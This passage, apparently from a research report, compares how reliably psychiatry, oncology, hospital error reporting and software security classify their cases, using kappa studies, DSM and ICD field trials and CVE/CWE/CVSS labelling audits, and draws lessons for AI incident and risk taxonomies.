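Still, long definitions have one clear advantage for validity, because people can argue with them. When Cisco merged its public description, its annotators' workbook and its classification prompt, it found that the three conflicted over whether criticising a public figure's professional performance is harassment. The staff had to debate the question and write down an answer. A two-sentence definition leaves that decision to each annotator or model, and nobody may notice that their decisions differ.

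The study compared raters who shared one company's constitution, so it can't show whether long definitions would bring different companies closer together. Two companies could each write a 300-line definition, get very consistent labels, and still disagree with each other as much as before. To test this, both companies could label the same conversations, and people who have experienced harassment but read neither definition could judge them too. If longer definitions make labels less valid, each company's raters will agree more with one another and less with those people.

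## How has medicine tested its classifications?

Medical researchers test a classification by having doctors diagnose the same patients independently, and by checking whether the diagnosis predicts anything, such as which treatment will work. Psychiatrists have studied agreement especially closely because they have few laboratory tests to settle disagreements. They found that explicit criteria improve agreement, though less in ordinary clinics than early trials suggested. They also found that doctors can agree on a diagnosis that is of little use in predicting the patient's future.

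### Two countries and eight videotapes

Around 1960, hospital statistics seemed to show that schizophrenia was about 50% more common in the United States than in England and Wales. The rate of first admissions for manic-depressive psychosis was about nine times as high in England and Wales as in the United States. *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry* notes that a real difference in schizophrenia would have been an important clue to its causes, but that doctors in the two countries might just have been using the diagnosis differently.

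The US-UK Diagnostic Project investigated which explanation was right. In 1969 John Cooper and colleagues compared consecutive admissions to an American state hospital and an English mental hospital. The project diagnosed both groups of patients independently of the hospitals. The two groups differed less in the project's diagnoses than in the hospitals' diagnoses, so part of the gap came from how hospital staff used the terms. Some of the gap remained, and Cooper and colleagues concluded that the patients differed too.

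The project also kept the patients the same and varied the psychiatrists. In 1971 Robert Kendell and colleagues reported showing videotaped interviews with eight patients to large audiences of psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. The American concept of schizophrenia was much broader than the British one. It included part of what British psychiatrists called depression, and many patients they would have diagnosed with mania, neurosis or a personality disorder. Anyone who had compared the two countries' schizophrenia rates had therefore committed a jingle fallacy, by assuming that the same name meant the same condition.

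### Writing the criteria down

Psychiatrists in the same country also disagreed. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Beck, Ward and colleagues, 1962), pairs of psychiatrists examined 153 patients separately. The pairs agreed on the specific diagnosis for 54% of all patients, and for 81% of those about whom both were certain.

The second edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), published by the American Psychiatric Association, described each disorder briefly and without formal criteria. According to *How "mood‐incongruent psychosis" was included under affective disorders in the DSM‐III*, the manual gave psychiatrists little guidance on telling schizophrenia from mania.

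In *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, Spitzer and Fleiss (1974) calculated kappa for the earlier studies and found values of 0.57 for schizophrenia and 0.41 for mood disorders. They argued that a classification must be reliable to be valid, though reliability does not guarantee validity.

Robert Spitzer then led the work on the third edition, DSM-III, published in 1980. It gave explicit criteria for each disorder, such as which symptoms a patient must have and for how long. In its field trials, kappa for schizophrenia was 0.81. Cooper took the same approach to the World Health Organization (WHO). He helped to produce the operational criteria for the WHO's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD-10), according to *John Edward Cooper, BA, BM (Oxon), DPM (Lond), FRCP, FRCPsych* (Nixon, 2025).

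The DSM-III trials probably overstated how much clinicians agreed. The clinicians chose which patients to include, and the organisers trusted them to work independently and to report every result. Only three diagnoses had 25 or more cases. Four of the published kappas were 1.00, or perfect agreement, but each was based on three patients or fewer.

### The DSM-5 field trials

The trials for the fifth edition corrected many of these faults. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports results from 11 academic centres. Staff screened patients as they arrived and deliberately sampled more of those with rarer conditions. They assigned each patient at random to two clinicians, who interviewed the patient on separate occasions without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. The clinicians interviewed in their normal style, then used a computerised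 checklist of symptoms. The sample included patients with several disorders, whom earlier trials had often excluded.

Of the 23 diagnoses with enough patients for a reasonably precise estimate, 14 had a kappa of at least 0.40. Agreement was good for post-traumatic stress disorder (0.67) but much lower for major depression (0.28) and generalised anxiety disorder (0.20). Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, a proposed new diagnosis, had a kappa of almost zero in adults.

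At the Houston site, clinicians assessed the same group of patients for both PTSD and depression, and kappa was 0.69 for PTSD and 0.25 for depression. The two disorders were about equally common there, so a difference in prevalence doesn't explain the gap. Together with prevalence, these kappas imply that when one clinician diagnosed PTSD, the other agreed about 82% of the time, compared with about 52% for depression. For generalised anxiety, which a Philadelphia site tested, the figure was only about 36%.

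Regier and colleagues point to patients who have several disorders at once as the source of the disagreement. For example, one clinician might find that a patient meets the criteria for PTSD, depression, generalised anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. The two would then disagree about three of the four diagnoses. New wording does not explain the disagreement, because the criteria for major depression had not changed since the previous edition, and the old and new criteria for generalised anxiety gave much the same kappa.

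This complicates the case for letting coders apply several labels to one incident, as AIAAIC does, because they then have to agree on when to stop. DSM-III had avoided the problem by ranking disorders, so that a diagnosis of schizophrenia, for example, overrode one of generalised anxiety. Later editions dropped much of the ranking because it discarded useful information about patients.

Agreement also varied between sites. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, and for mild neurocognitive disorder it was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 in Los Angeles. A trial at a single site could have made either diagnosis look very reliable or very unreliable, depending on the site.

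### The argument over an acceptable kappa

In January 2012, before the results were out, members of the DSM-5 team argued that psychiatrists should expect less agreement. They called a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 a realistic goal and one between 0.2 and 0.4 acceptable. In support, they cited other branches of medicine, where doctors who examined the same patients twice had kappas of 0.36 to 0.60 for spotting anaemia from the inner eyelid and 0.07 to 0.26 for pelvic examinations.

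In *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012) objected to the lower standard for DSM-5 because researchers had traditionally called any kappa below 0.4 poor. DSM-III had achieved 0.66 overall in the part of its trials most like the DSM-5 trials, so they saw any result below 0.6 as a cause for concern. They also noted that a study of children's skin infections, cited in support of the lower standard, had called its own kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor".

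In a reply printed with the letter, the DSM-5 team argued that the DSM-III figures were unreliable and that standards should reflect the agreement found for diagnoses that are useful in practice. The criticism of the DSM-III figures is convincing, but the case for the proposed standard is weaker. It assumes that the diagnoses are useful, and lower agreement on pelvic examinations does little to help a patient whose diagnosis is disputed. When the results appeared, Regier and colleagues called the range from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable" rather than acceptable.

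### Two clinicians in the same room

The field study for ICD-11, WHO's next edition, produced much higher scores. In *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses* (Reed, Sharan and colleagues, 2018), 339 clinicians assessed 1,806 patients in 13 countries. Kappa ranged from 0.45 for long-lasting mild depression to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder.

But Reed and colleagues had the two clinicians see the patient together. One interviewed the patient while the other watched and could ask further questions at the end, and then each made a diagnosis alone. In the DSM-5 trials, the clinicians interviewed the patient separately, so a patient might mention a manic episode to one and not to the other. Psychiatric News explains that rating the same material at the same time inflates agreement, because it leaves out how differently a patient can present on another day. Reed and colleagues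 chose their design to find faults in the guidelines while they could still correct them. They warn that their figures aren't comparable with those for DSM-5.

The table adds the older results, as compiled by Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*.

| Diagnosis | 1974 re-analysis | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials | ICD-11 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
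| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.41 (all mood disorders) | 0.83 (all mood disorders) | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Depression | As above | As above | 0.28 | 0.64 (single episode), 0.74 (recurrent) |
| Anxiety (generalised anxiety in the last two columns) | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| PTSD | – | – | 0.67 | 0.49 |

PTSD is the exception, with a lower score under the easier design. The DSM-5 result came from two sites that treat military veterans, where nearly half the patients already seemed to have PTSD and the staff must have been very used to diagnosing it. ICD-11 also separates PTSD from a new diagnosis, complex PTSD, which gives clinicians another way to disagree. The ICD-11 study had only 51 PTSD diagnoses, so chance may also have contributed to the difference.

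Doctors can disagree even when they have identical information. Boberg and colleagues asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to use ICD-10 to diagnose two written cases each, from a set of nine. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, and two doctors chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. More experienced doctors did no better. The similarity to the 54% from 1962 is partly a coincidence, because the psychiatrists in that earlier study examined real patients and chose from a different list of diagnoses.

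Agreement depended heavily on the case. For a typical case of bipolar disorder, 94% of doctors gave the expected diagnosis. For a case written to meet the criteria for schizophrenia, but with prominent obsessions, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. Under ICD-10, schizophrenia takes precedence in such cases, but many doctors evidently did not apply this rule. Nobody had told them to work through the criteria, so the study measures the manual as doctors use it rather than as it was meant to be used.

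Scripted interviews, in which the clinician reads out set questions, make diagnoses more consistent, but some disagreement remains. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders* (Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues, 2026) pooled 46 studies and found an average kappa of 0.65 for mental disorders, though results varied widely between studies.

### Validity and utility

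Regier and colleagues use fever as an example of a sign that doctors can assess reliably but that doesn't identify patients with the same underlying illness.

In 1970 Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, psychiatrists in St Louis, proposed five kinds of evidence that a diagnosis is valid:

- a clear clinical description;
- laboratory findings that patients share;
- criteria that exclude people with other disorders;
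- follow-up studies that show a similar course over time;
- family studies that show the disorder runs in families.

Robins and Guze applied their list to schizophrenia. Patients who recovered tended to have different family histories from those who did not, so they concluded that the patients who recovered had a different illness rather than a mild form of the same one. Later versions of the list, including the one in Regier and colleagues' report, add a shared response to treatment. The approach applies Cronbach and Meehl's idea of construct validity, because each item is a prediction that could fail.

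Few psychiatric diagnoses pass all these tests. In 2003 Kendell, who had run the videotape study, and Assen Jablensky argued that psychiatrists were confusing validity with usefulness. Spitzer and Fleiss, for example, had defined validity in 1974 as a system's utility for its various purposes. Kendell and Jablensky considered a diagnosis valid only if it has a natural boundary, with few patients falling between it and neighbouring diagnoses, or if researchers have identified the biological fault behind it. They considered it useful if it helps a doctor predict the patient's future or response to treatment. By these standards, most psychiatric diagnoses were not known to be valid, but many were very useful.

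Utility has also come to include ease of use and value in communication, which WHO counts alongside help in managing patients. In *Clinical utility of ICD-11 diagnostic guidelines for high-burden mental disorders*, the 339 clinicians from the field study rated the new guidelines very positively and found them easy to use. These ratings are good evidence that clinicians will adopt the guidelines, but they don't show that patients will do better. Praise from the users of an AI risk taxonomy has the same limitation.

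### Dimensions instead of boxes

If disorders have no natural boundaries, it may be better to measure how much of each problem a person has. In 2017 researchers published the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which they built from statistics on which symptoms tend to occur together. It scores people on a few broad dimensions and on narrower ones within them. Depression, generalised anxiety and PTSD belong to the same part of a dimension called internalising. The two clinicians who disagreed about how many disorders a patient had might well have given that patient similar internalising scores.

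Even with dimensions, somebody has to choose a cut-off, because a doctor either prescribes a drug or doesn't, and an insurer either pays or refuses. People will disagree about patients close to that cut-off. DSM-5 partly adopted a dimensional approach when it replaced alcohol abuse and alcohol dependence with one disorder, graded by how many of 11 symptoms a patient has, with two enough for a diagnosis. The new disorder had a kappa of 0.40 in the field trials, so agreeing on the diagnosis was still not easy.

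Symptoms that occur together can need different treatments. HiTOP can describe how conditions overlap well, but only a treatment trial can show whether doctors should treat them differently.

### A split that changed treatment

The division of breast cancers into those with and without receptors for oestrogen passed this test. Oestrogen is a hormone that helps tumours with the receptors to grow. The two types can look alike to a patient, but they respond differently to tamoxifen, a drug that blocks the receptor. In pooled trials, about five years of tamoxifen cut deaths from receptor-positive cancer by roughly a third over 15 years and had little or no effect on receptor-negative cancer.

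Doctors can therefore use the split to decide who should get the drug, and spare other patients the side effects of a treatment that won't help them. Its usefulness doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the categories natural. The boundary is partly a convention, because tumours vary in how many of their cells have the receptor. In 2010, American guidelines lowered the usual threshold from 10% of cells to 1%, because patients with few positive cells might still benefit.

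Reliability matters even for a category as well founded as this one. The expert panel that wrote those guidelines estimated that up to a fifth of receptor tests worldwide might be wrong. Laboratories had a strong reason to standardise their methods, because a false negative can keep a patient from getting an effective drug. Psychiatrists rarely know so exactly what harm a wrong diagnosis does.

### A contested merger

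For autism, DSM-5 instead merged autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder and a leftover category into a single autism spectrum disorder. Asperger's had applied to people with autistic traits but no delay in early language. A 2012 study of 12 American and Canadian university clinics had found that the choice between these labels depended heavily on the clinic, even though children's scores on standard tests were similar across clinics. The old boundary had much the same weakness as the boundary of schizophrenia, which had differed between the two sides of the Atlantic.

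The merged category was among the most reliable in the DSM-5 trials, with a kappa of 0.69. That doesn't prove the merger improved agreement, because the trials did not report a kappa for the old categories in the same children.

Many people with Asperger's objected to losing a name that had become part of their identity, and families feared losing access to support. The evidence on how many people would lose an autism diagnosis was mixed. At one field trial site, the share of the clinic's patients diagnosed with autism was 23% under the old criteria and 24% under the new ones. At the other, it fell from 26% to 19%. Regier and colleagues found that a new diagnosis, social communication disorder, offset the fall. This diagnosis covers people who have difficulty with social communication but not the repetitive behaviour or fixed interests that an autism diagnosis now requires.

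Changing a child's diagnosis from autism to social communication disorder could affect a family's access to services, because schools and insurers had built services around autism and the new label had no comparable track record. Regier and colleagues expected the new label to lead to more focused treatment but gave no evidence that it did. Two 2012 re-analyses of older records disagreed about how many people would keep their diagnosis. One found that 91% of children with an existing diagnosis would keep it, and the other found 61% overall and only 25% for Asperger's. The final manual protected people with a well-established diagnosis, so the risk fell mainly on those whom doctors had not yet assessed.

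Nobody had shown that a treatment worked for Asperger's and failed for autism, or the reverse, so the old split lacked the kind of evidence that tamoxifen provides for classifying breast cancers by oestrogen receptor status. But merging the two diagnoses affected services and people's identities, and kappa, which measures agreement between raters, can't measure those effects.

### Medication errors and injuries in hospital

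Hospitals' records of their own mistakes are the closest medical counterpart to a database of AI incidents. An American index of medication errors has nine categories, A to I. Category A is for circumstances that could cause an error, the equivalent of a hazard in an AI incident database. Category B covers errors that never reached the patient, and later categories cover increasingly serious outcomes, through temporary and permanent harm to death. In a 2007 study, people who handled such reports at different hospitals sorted the same written cases into these categories and agreed with a kappa of 0.61.

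That is about twice the weighted kappa of 0.31 for harm severity in MIT's pilot, although the two statistics and sets of cases differ. The medication index's questions may be easier to answer, because records usually show whether the drug reached the patient and whether the patient then needed treatment or a longer hospital stay. Coders using AI severity scales often have to weigh harms such as lost privacy, for which there is no comparable record.

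In medicine too, reviewers agree less about blame than about harm. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, doctors reviewed about 30,000 hospital records from New York in 1984. When reviewers checked one another's work, kappa was 0.61 for whether medical care had injured the patient but only 0.24 for whether the care had been negligent, even though doctors made both judgements from the same records. Coders who must decide whether a company was careless in an AI incident are likely to have similar difficulty agreeing, so it would be better to record that judgement separately from what happened.

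### Lessons for AI risk taxonomies

The design of the US-UK project would transfer easily to AI incident databases. If two databases report different shares of malicious use, one team could code a sample from both, which would show whether the databases contain different kinds of incident. The staff of both databases could then code one shared sample, which would show whether the two staffs apply the category differently.

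In most tests of AI incident coding, as in the ICD-11 study, the coders read the same reports. The scores probably overstate how much coders would agree if they each had to find their own sources. A test modeled on the DSM-5 trials would give two coders only the name of an incident and let them investigate separately. It should also include many cases that don't fit the categories neatly, since textbook examples made psychiatrists look far more consistent than they were.

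Robins and Guze's follow-up studies are harder to copy for AI, because the system behind an incident may be obsolete within months. Depression will still be much the same illness when a patient returns in five years. Some follow-up is possible for common harms. For example, banks could keep the records needed to test whether the call-back rule works better against fraud than against faulty software.

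For risks that have not yet occurred, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control, there are no cases to follow or outcomes to compare. Coders could agree perfectly on how to classify such scenarios without anyone knowing whether the categories predict what would happen. Doctors cannot give and withhold a drug in the same patient at the same time, but AI researchers can copy a model, apply a safeguard to only one copy, and test both on the same tasks. This could show whether two suspected kinds of failure respond to different safeguards, provided the models behave in the test as they would in use.

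## What happened when software security classified its flaws?

Security specialists gave each known software flaw its own number, separate from any classification, so researchers can check how different organisations labelled the same flaw. Most labels for the type of flaw are defensible, though many are vague. Severity scores are much less reliable, and many people score the same flaw differently when they rate it again.

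### Fifty flaws and three questions

In the 1970s two American projects sorted security flaws in operating systems. RISOS put 17 flaws into seven categories. Protection Analysis recorded more than 100 flaws and sorted them first into ten categories and later into four. Its researchers never published the full collection, which no longer exists, so nobody can re-sort those flaws under a better scheme.

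Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) published 50 documented flaws in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, classifying each by how it got into the system, when it got in, and where in the system it was. To classify how a flaw got in, they first separated flaws inserted on purpose from accidents, because the remedies differ. More testing and code review should catch accidents, but if most serious flaws were malicious, hiring more trustworthy programmers might be better.

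Of the 50 flaws, 22 arose during requirements and design, and 15 while programmers were writing the source code. Landwehr and colleagues warned that the flaws weren't a representative sample, so these counts don't show when flaws usually arise.

They also wrote that a taxonomy "implicitly embodies a theory" of its subject, and people could disagree with theirs. They treated viruses as flaws, but *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* repeats an objection that the flaw is whatever defect let the virus in.

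### One overflow, several categories

Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, wanted a scheme that would give each flaw exactly one place, as biologists do for each species. They tried to classify two flaws under RISOS, Protection Analysis and a newer scheme by Taimur Aslam. Each flaw fitted several categories in every scheme.

One of the two was in fingerd, a Unix program that answered requests for information about a computer's users. The program set aside a fixed amount of memory for each request but never checked the request's length. A request too long for that space spilled into neighbouring memory and could overwrite the address of the instructions that the program would run next. An attacker could use this to make the computer run code contained in the request. The Morris worm, which disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, spread partly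 this way.

Under RISOS, the category depends on which part of the system the classifier considers:

| Viewpoint | What went wrong | RISOS category |
|---|---|---|
| fingerd | It did not check the length of the request | Incomplete parameter validation |
| The program that sent the request | It could ignore the limit on length | Violable prohibition/limit |
| The operating system | It let an outsider run instructions without permission | Inadequate identification/authentication/authorization |

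A flaw's class also depends on the level of abstraction. If the classifier ignores the details of the request and treats the overwritten address as a value that the operating system should protect, the problem is that this value changed unexpectedly, so the flaw belongs under "asynchronous validation/inadequate serialization".

All of these descriptions are true, but they suggest different repairs. A programmer can make fingerd check the length, and an operating system can refuse to run anything stored as data. Limiting the length in the sending program wouldn't stop attackers, who can write their own sending program. Two classifiers could fully understand the flaw and still disagree, because RISOS didn't specify which viewpoint to use.

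### Numbering flaws before sorting them

In 1999 MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly known flaw an identifier, a short description and references. CVE-2022-1160 identifies a flaw in the text editor Vim. The identifier contains a year but no information about the type of flaw, so it stays the same if someone corrects the classification. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) reports that 458 organisations in 40 countries could assign these identifiers by mid-2025. These organisations include software companies, security researchers and open-source projects.

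A separate list, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), covers types of flaw. It grew out of *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration*, which proposed extending the CVE idea to tools that scan code for mistakes. A weakness in CWE can have more than one parent, so the list is a graph rather than a tree. Several *views* arrange the entries for different users. One view groups them into families for software developers, and another gives the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) a shorter list to choose from.

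MITRE's mapping guidance addresses both problems that Bishop and Bailey raised. MITRE tells labellers to record the root cause rather than the consequence, which settles the viewpoint, and to choose the most specific entry that applies, which settles the level of abstraction. It also marks entries that are too broad as "discouraged" or "prohibited" for labelling. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) counted 842 entries that MITRE allows. Some choices remain difficult. For example, the fingerd flaw would fit both "Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input" and "Stack-based Buffer Overflow".

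A third system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates how severe a flaw is. In version 3.1, someone answers eight questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and how badly it could expose private data. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or more is "critical". FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, warns that this severity score does not measure risk.

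If two organisations report different proportions of memory errors, a researcher can use the shared CVE numbers to find the flaws both have labelled and compare the labels one by one. Totals alone don't allow this. The US-UK psychiatry project had to film patients and show the tapes to doctors in both countries to make the same kind of comparison.

### Do organisations assign the same type?

*Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (2024) compared the NVD's labels with those of Red Hat, a company that distributes Linux. The two gave different CWE types to 44.3% of the flaws that both had classified.

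That figure includes differences that hardly matter. For CVE-2023-38545, the NVD chose "Out-of-bounds Write", while Red Hat chose a broader category of memory errors that contains it. A raw mismatch rate counts this the same as a case where one organisation reports a memory error and the other a missing password check.

Nong and colleagues tried to separate vague labels from wrong ones. They examined 15,556 flaws in open-source software from 2017 to 2026, all with public fixes. A system built on language models read each flaw's description, its fix and the relevant code, then chose a CWE type without seeing the NVD's label. A different language model then judged the NVD's label against the evidence.

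| Verdict on the NVD's label | Share of flaws |
|---|---|
| Same as the system's choice | 49.7% |
| Overlaps with the system's choice, for example because it is broader | 25.0% |
| Different but defensible | 6.4% |
| Right, and the system was wrong | 15.3% |
| Inconsistent with the evidence | 3.6% |

The 49.7% exact-match rate understates the quality of the NVD's labels. The system could choose only from the 842 allowed entries, so it could never match the 2,536 flaws whose labels MITRE discourages or prohibits. Without those flaws, the rate would be about 59%. About 96% of the labels were at least defensible, counting every verdict except the last.

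People then reviewed the 564 labels in the last row and confirmed that 434 were wrong, or 2.8% of the sample. They did not review the other labels, so some errors probably remain. In an earlier test, the judging model had caught 84% of labels known to be wrong.

The most common error, 23% of those confirmed, was recording a consequence as the cause. In one case, encryption software could reuse a number meant to be used only once, which made it easier for attackers to recover a secret key. The NVD filed this under exposure of sensitive information, so a developer searching for this encryption mistake would miss it. Public descriptions contribute to such errors because they often explain what an attacker can achieve but leave out the faulty code.

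Nong and colleagues recommend judging a label's reliability by which organisation reported the flaw. The exact-match rate was 84% for Wordfence, which specialises in WordPress security, and 39% for Red Hat. But much of this difference could come from the kinds of flaws each organisation handles. Wordfence deals mostly with website flaws, and some of those are easy to label. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in visitors' browsers, had an exact-match rate of 89% across all organisations. Nong and colleagues explain differences between programming languages in a similar way.

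They also conclude that labelling has deteriorated, but the trend is weak. The share of labels inconsistent with the evidence rose from 1–2.5% in 2017–2018 to roughly 3–5% in 2021–2026, but it peaked at 6.1% in 2019 and was slightly below average in 2026.

### Two inspectors and the same code

Neither of these studies had people label flaws independently to measure agreement. *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications* (El Emam and Wieczorek, 1998) came closer, though it covered software defects in general, not just security flaws. At a German company, pairs of inspectors read the same code separately and sorted the defects they found into 11 types, such as documentation, interface and memory.

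Kappa was 0.66 for one pair, based on 99 defects, and 0.82 for the other, based on 41. Developers had trouble telling "data" defects from "assignment" defects. Merging the two types raised the first pair's kappa to 0.73 and left the second pair's unchanged.

These scores are good, but they cover only the 140 of 605 recorded defects that both inspectors found. A defect that two people notice may also be easier to classify. El Emam and Wieczorek simulated how the inspectors would have labelled the rest, and kappa almost never fell below 0.6. However, the simulation relied largely on how each inspector had classified the defects they did find. About two-thirds of the defects that both inspectors in the second pair found concerned documentation, and such defects are presumably easy to recognise.

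The inspectors agreed much more on how to classify defects than on which defects were present. Most tests of AI incident coding don't measure the second kind of agreement.

### Do they assign the same severity?

Zhang and colleagues compared the severity scores that the NVD and the reporting organisations gave to the same 44,000 or so flaws. The scores differed for 61% of them. For 73% of the 266 organisations, the NVD and the organisation answered at least one of the eight scoring questions differently on at least half of the flaws.

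Some of the differences are legitimate. If a company ships software with protections switched on that make a flaw harder to exploit, a lower score is right for its customers. NVD analysts told Zhang and colleagues that they may assume the worst when a description leaves out important facts, but the company that wrote the software often knows those facts.

A single organisation can also score seemingly identical flaws differently. Microsoft had 291 groups of flaws with word-for-word identical descriptions, and 207 contained conflicting answers. Much of this conflict arose because Microsoft reused standard descriptions for different flaws. But when Zhang and colleagues also required the same CWE type and product, 75 of 159 groups still conflicted. Either Microsoft's staff were inconsistent or they relied on details that the public record doesn't contain. In both cases, outsiders can't reproduce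 the scores from the record.

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to each score four flaws from a set of eight. One was a stored cross-site scripting flaw, in which malicious code sits on a web page and runs when someone opens it. 58% said an attack would need another person to do something, and the rest said it would not. The answer should be yes, because the official examples count visiting the page as doing something.

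Wunder and colleagues compared people's answers about five flaws. For each flaw, people split about 60 to 40 on "scope", which is whether the flaw can affect anything beyond the vulnerable component. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again. Of those participants, 68% gave at least one flaw a different severity band, such as "high" instead of "medium". Across all 118 repeated ratings, 43% changed band.

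These results probably overstate the inconsistency for an average flaw, because Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had found troublesome, though the flaws were of common types. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, yet 30% of participants had never read them. Guidance can't improve agreement among people who don't read it, and the same is likely to be true of a long codebook for AI incidents.

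Version 4 of CVSS replaced the scope question with separate questions about damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) describes. Those questions look easier to answer, though version 3 was still the most widely used in 2025.

### The database falls behind

NIST's NVD has had a backlog of unlabelled flaws since early 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), NIST computer scientist Harold Booth said in April 2026 that reports kept increasing and the agency could not keep up. NIST moved backlogged flaws published before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled" (NIST, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that flaws known to have been exploited are exempt.

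Errors will therefore last longer. Nong and colleagues describe a 2026 flaw in which a program could run Python code hidden in a log file. It is labeled as tampering with database queries, although no database was involved. The NVD has not scheduled the record for review, so it has not corrected the label.

NIST will also no longer routinely add its own severity score when the reporting organisation has supplied one. This saves work and spares users from conflicting scores. But Zhang and colleagues could measure disagreement only because two organisations had scored the same flaws. With one score per flaw, the records won't show disagreement, even if judgement is as inconsistent as before. NIST could still measure it by scoring a small random sample of these flaws itself, without looking at the existing scores.

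Nong and colleagues suggest that their system could propose CWE labels for people to review. This should help with the backlog, but reviewers who see the system's label first can't check it independently.

### Did a category lead to safer software?

A memory-safety flaw lets a program use memory it shouldn't, as fingerd did. In the programming languages C and C++, programmers are largely responsible for avoiding such mistakes. Languages such as Java and Rust prevent most of them automatically.

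In 2019 Microsoft said that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year were memory-safety flaws. Google found a similar share among serious flaws in its Chrome browser. American security agencies later urged software companies to move to memory-safe languages. Google's Android team began writing much of its new code in them. In 2024 Google reported that Android's memory-safety flaws had fallen from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50. Their share of all Android flaws fell from 76% to 24%.

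Together, these figures imply that the number of other flaws went up, so a general improvement in Android's security can't explain the fall. The change of language is the most plausible cause, but this was not a controlled experiment, and Google was also improving its testing and other defences against memory errors over the same period.

The memory-safety category was useful mainly because it showed that one measure could prevent a large share of serious flaws. Sorting flaws by consequence would have hidden this, because it would have separated out-of-bounds reads, which can leak secrets, from out-of-bounds writes, which can let an attacker take over the machine. The same programming languages prevent both. Memory-safety flaws share a remedy, much as cancers with oestrogen receptors share a response to treatment.

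The category's breadth also helped. The most common mix-up that Nong and colleagues found was labelling an out-of-bounds read as an out-of-bounds write. That matters to someone studying a particular flaw, but it doesn't change the total for memory safety. A category can guide a decision well even if labellers often confuse its subcategories.

The CWE list itself deserves less of the credit. Programmers knew about buffer overflows decades before the list existed, and Java, which prevents them, dates from 1995. Microsoft and Google were counting flaws in their own products and had access to the code, so they could probably have made the same case with any scheme that grouped flaws by cause. The category would also have had little practical use without languages fast enough to replace C. Rust, which was designed to be that fast, reached its first stable version only in 2015.

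### What AI incident databases have copied

The AI Incident Database has adopted the most important idea from software security, which is to keep an incident's identifier separate from its classification. It gives each incident a number and attaches labels from several taxonomies, so the cloned-voice fraud of 2019 remains incident 200 no matter how people classify it. Researchers can compare CSET's labels with MIT's for the same event if both have classified it.

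But no shared number links entries in different databases. The OECD's monitor has its own entry for what appears to be the same fraud, and someone has to read both entries to match them. A researcher who adds up the two databases could count the fraud twice.

Permanent numbers would help for categories too. When MITRE retires a CWE entry, it marks the entry as deprecated and doesn't reuse its number. MIT's category 4.3, by contrast, still means different things in different copies.

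AI incidents are also harder to number than software flaws. Under the CVE rules, two flaws generally get separate numbers if developers can fix them independently. There is no equally simple test for whether the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was one incident or thousands. AI incident databases could still agree on a convention, such as one number for each event and another for the wider pattern it belongs to.

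They also have no equivalent of a software fix, which shows what was wrong with the code. Nong and colleagues could audit labels because every flaw in their sample had a fix. The only public evidence for the 2019 fraud is one newspaper report, and a shared number would only make it easier to see that every database relied on that report.

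## Does splitting a category change what people notice and fund?

In most experiments, people judge a category more likely or more important when it is split into parts, and tend to give it more money. When a category is left off a list, they largely forget about it. Knowledge of the subject weakens both effects but doesn't remove them. Most of this evidence comes from studies of cars, medicine and invented choices, so the size of these effects for AI risks is uncertain.

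### A car that won't start

A *fault tree* is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, with broad causes as its main branches and narrower causes beneath them. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of a 1978 paper, describes experiments with a tree for a car that won't start. The main figures appear in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

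One group of 93 students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures fell under each of six named causes and a seventh category, "all other problems". Another 29 students saw a shorter tree, without the starting system, the ignition system or mischief. The instructions told both groups that the named causes probably didn't cover everything, so the second group should have put the missing causes under "other".

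| Cause | Full tree | Short tree | Short tree, if students had allowed for the missing causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | 26% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | 19% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | 8% |
| Starting system | 20% | – | – |
| Ignition system | 14% | – | – |
| Mischief | 5% | – | – |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 47% |

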